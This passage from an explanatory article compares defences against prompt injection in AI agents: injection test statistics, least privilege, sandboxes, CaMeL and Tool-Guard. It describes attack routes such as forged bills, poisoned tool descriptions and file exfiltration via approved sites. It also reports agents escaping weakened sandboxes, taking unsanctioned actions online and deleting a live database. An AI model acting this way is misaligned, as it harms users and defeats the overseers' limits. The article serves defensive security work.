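| Coding (40 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | 23 | 13 | 4 |
| Computer use (14 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The safeguard in the browser test was auto mode. The other two tests used only a probe on incoming text.

Anthropic also used a set of 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan, a security company, chosen because they worked on several companies' models. An attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards.

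The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts these results with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. But Anthropic also found that, in at least some cases, Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

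Other companies have published less. VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from the first half of 2026 lists one injection test using known attacks for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and none for Google's Gemini 3 models. The case for optimism therefore rests mostly on one company's tests of its own products.

### What zero in 129 allows

Let p be the true share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed. If the scenarios are independent and representative of real use, the chance of seeing no successes in 129 is (1 − p)^129. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of that result is

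    p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023

The browser result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Counting all 1,290 attempts would give a bound ten times lower, but the attempts weren't independent. Without safeguards, about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in the same 11 scenarios, where more than 40% of attempts worked.

A true rate well below 2.3% could still matter. If attacks succeeded in one scenario in 1,000, a test of this size would show no successful attacks 88% of the time. At that rate, a criminal who attacked 100,000 agents would hijack about 100.

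The results for weaker models are better evidence that auto mode itself works. Opus 5 resisted most of the attacks on its own, so auto mode had only about 11 vulnerable scenarios to deal with. With Opus 4.8, auto mode cut the number of vulnerable scenarios from 81 to one, and with Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, from 71 to none.

The coding results are less reassuring, because even with the probe on, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded at least once in one scenario out of ten. Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely know the exact set-up they are attacking and risk detection if they keep trying. That is a fair argument about attacks on one person's assistant, but someone attacking a popular product can buy a copy and practise on it.

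Nasr and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that published defences did much worse against attackers who adapted to them. In August 2026, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he said beat auto mode 80% of the time, though Willison, who relays the claim, doesn't give the number of runs. In that attack the model never obeyed a planted instruction, so the result doesn't contradict the browser test, but it shows that an agent can resist injection and still be open to attack.

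Willison, a long-standing sceptic, accepts that training has made injection much harder. He cites a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails trying to extract a secret from an assistant based on Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. He still wouldn't deploy an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. That limit seems right. A small, uncertain failure rate is acceptable for an assistant that sorts emails, because the user can sort them again, but not for one that could empty a savings account.

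### Fewer permissions

Least privilege, one of the oldest restrictions in computer security, means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The bill-paying assistant needs to read emails and make payments, but it doesn't need to delete emails or change the bank password. Without those permissions, it can't do either, even if an email contains instructions to do so.

The user can also reduce what is at stake. If the assistant pays from a separate account that holds 600 and has no overdraft, no attack on the assistant can take more than 600. The same limit applies if the assistant misreads a bill or pays too readily. Help Net Security reports that OWASP makes a similar argument, using the example of the coding agent that deleted a live Replit database. No attacker was involved, but one could have exploited the same permissions.

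In mid-2026, attackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link the accounts to new email addresses. According to Willison, Meta had connected the chatbot to a system that could carry out the whole account-recovery process. The requests were plain, with no hidden text for an injection detector to find. The chatbot should never have been able to grant them on its own.

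Least privilege is limited because the task itself may need dangerous permissions, which is why the bill-paying assistant breaks the Rule of Two.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox restricts which files an agent can open and which network addresses it can reach. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) explains that Claude Code's sandbox does both, and that the surrounding infrastructure enforces these limits whatever the model decides. Within those limits, the agent can work without asking for approval at every step.

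Suppose the harness lets the bill-paying assistant connect only to the email provider and the bank. If an email tells it to load a web address containing the user's account number, the connection fails. But the assistant could still send the number in an email, because a network limit can't block a connection that the agent needs for its work.

Network limits also help when there is no attacker. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran cyber tests in which it deliberately gave agents open internet access, with the developers' cyber safeguards off. Across 122 attempts, it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it directed at real people. The agents didn't have to break out of a restricted environment to do this.

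OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, is a restriction of this kind. It limits outgoing requests that could carry private data to an attacker, but OpenAI warns that planted instructions can still reach the model and make its answers wrong. The mode also removes some useful functions, and OpenAI's head of security recommends it only for people at higher risk.

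Restrictions can fail too. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could leak files even though it could connect only to approved sites. Anthropic's own service was one of those sites, and the files went to an attacker's account there. As Exame notes, permission to connect to a site allows more than the operation the developer had in mind.

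A known gap in a fixed rule is usually easier to fix than a weakness in a detector. Claude's web-reading tool once accepted only addresses that came from the user, a search or pages it had already read. A researcher used links in pages it had read to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic stopped the tool accepting links from those pages, which closed that route completely. Retraining a detector on an attack it has missed may only lower the chance that it misses the next version.

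An agent must not be able to change the limits of its own sandbox. OWASP lists a flaw in OpenAI's Codex that let the agent's output do this. Models also differ in how readily they exploit a gap in the sandbox. Anthropic tested several in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could only be solved by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%. This is a large improvement, but Anthropic warns developers in its documentation not to treat a model's behaviour as a security control.

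### CaMeL: planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that fixes the agent's steps before the agent reads emails or other outside data, so a stranger's email can't add new steps. CaMeL also records where every value came from.

CaMeL uses two models. The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the contents of an email. The reading model sees the emails but has no tools. For "please pay the plumber", the process would be roughly as follows:

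1. The planning model writes a short program:

       email   = find_latest_email("plumber bill")
       details = read(email, "amount and account number")
       pay(details.account, details.amount)

2. The harness runs the first line and labels the resulting text as coming from an email.
3. For the second line, the reading model extracts the amount and the account number. It must return them in a fixed form, and both values keep the email's label.
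4. Before the third line runs, ordinary code checks the values and their labels against a policy for the payment tool. If the policy forbids the payment, the harness stops or asks the user.

Suppose the email also tells the assistant to forward the user's bank statements. Even if the reading model is completely fooled, it has no tool for sending anything, and the program has no line that forwards the statements. The attacker can influence only the two values the program asked for.

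Labels carry over when the program combines values. If it computes v from v_1 to v_n, then

    sources(v) = sources(v_1) ∪ ... ∪ sources(v_n)

If the assistant subtracts a deposit listed in the bank's records from the total on the bill, the result has two sources, the bank and the email. A developer could then write this policy for payments:

    allow pay(account, amount) if
        account is in confirmed_accounts
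        or sources(account) = {user}
    otherwise ask the user

The policy treats every unconfirmed account number from an email the same way, even if a malicious instruction caused the reading model to output it. A policy should also limit the payment amount, since the amount comes from the email too.

Labels can also record who may see a value. If the user asks the assistant to email the plumber, the harness can refuse to include anything from the payment history, because the plumber isn't allowed to see it.

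CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in *AgentDojo*, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent with no defence. Some tasks don't suit a plan made in advance. If the user says "do what my landlord's email asks", the planning model can't write the steps without reading the email, and letting the email supply them would again let untrusted text control what the agent does.

### What CaMeL cannot prevent

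The forged bill still reaches the payment step. The program is correct: it finds the bill, reads the account number and pays that account. But the account number is the attacker's. Without the payment policy, CaMeL would send the attacker the money. With the policy, it asks the user to approve the payment, and the user may do so without checking.

CaMeL also can't guarantee that what the assistant tells the user is true. If the user asks for a summary of the plumber's emails, a planted sentence can distort the summary without any forbidden tool call. The user may then act on the distorted summary.

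The planning model can also make its own mistakes. It could write a program that searches for the electrician's bill and pays it, or one that deletes old emails without being asked. According to the labels, either action would follow from the user's request, so only a policy on that particular action would stop it.

Information can escape without appearing in any value. Suppose a program sends an email only if the user's balance is above a certain amount. Whoever receives the email learns something about the balance, even if the message doesn't mention it. Stricter tracking can cover some of these cases, but it blocks more legitimate work.

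As with any fixed rule, somebody also has to write the policies in advance, which is hard to do for a coding agent.

### Isolated planning for tool descriptions

CaMeL's planning model still has to read the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description could influence the program before any email arrives. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this threat with Tool-Guard, a system that uses "isolated planning". Here the term means separating the tools' descriptions from one another, not planning before the agent reads untrusted text.

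Suppose a currency converter's description contains an instruction about payments, and the assistant proposes paying a stranger. Tool-Guard responds in four steps:

1. One judge model checks whether the call fits the user's request and the work so far. Another checks whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier tool outputs. Neither sees the tool descriptions.
2. If either check fails, the harness moves the payment tool to a separate list.
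3. The planning model runs twice, once with the descriptions of the tools on that list and once with all the others. It can now plan a payment without seeing the converter's description.
4. The harness picks one of the proposed calls and repeats the checks before running it.

In a test with GPT-4o-mini on *AgentDojo*, Tool-Guard cut the attack success rate from 10.31% to zero. When attackers optimised the descriptions against the checks, they succeeded 2.06% of the time with Tool-Guard and 15.45% without it. The average running time was 3.7 times as long with Tool-Guard. All the models tested are now old, and newer ones might behave differently with or without the defence.

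The detectors did most of the blocking. When Shi and colleagues removed the isolation and kept the detectors, the attack success rate stayed at 2.06% in that test, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 72.16% to 55.67%, and from 58.76% to 26.80% under attack. Isolation helped because it let the agent continue after an alarm, which an agent with only the detectors often could not do.

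The dispute over detection therefore applies to Tool-Guard too. Its checks are language models, so they can miss things, and the second check reads earlier tool outputs, which may contain text written by a stranger. Tool-Guard also wouldn't stop a forged bill, because the bill's account number appears in an earlier tool output.

### Which threats suit which defence

Restriction suits threats where a developer can say in advance what must never happen, but detection is more suitable when an action is right or wrong depending on the situation.

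| Threat | Main defence | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Private data sent to an unknown website | Restriction | The agent rarely needs to contact unknown sites with private data in hand |
| A false account number in a bill or saved note | Restriction | The number looks genuine, but its source is known |
| A planted instruction to pay a stranger | Restriction | The list of confirmed accounts stops it even if the agent obeys |
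| A planted instruction to a coding agent | Both | The agent needs a wide range of commands, so a sandbox limits the damage and detectors look for misuse inside it |
| A poisoned tool description | Both | Checks can catch the resulting call, and isolation lets the task continue |
| The wrong permitted target, such as the electrician | Detection | The tool and the account are both allowed, so only the user's request shows the mistake |
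| An overeager deletion | Both | A detector can compare it with the request, and a backup outside the agent's reach makes a miss recoverable |
| A misleading summary or false assurance | Detection, with limited success | The harm comes from what the user reads, which limits on tools don't control |

For threats that need both detection and restriction, the developer should set the restriction first, because it determines how much damage a missed attack can do. A detector that misses one attack in a hundred may be good enough for a coding agent that works on a copy of a project with no live passwords and no open internet connection, but it would be a poor choice for an agent with access to the company's only database.

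For the bill-paying assistant, fixed rules on payments and outgoing emails should guard against the most damaging failures, and a decision detector should catch mistakes the rules allow. Screening incoming emails for planted instructions is worth adding if it causes few false alarms, but protecting the user's money shouldn't depend on it.
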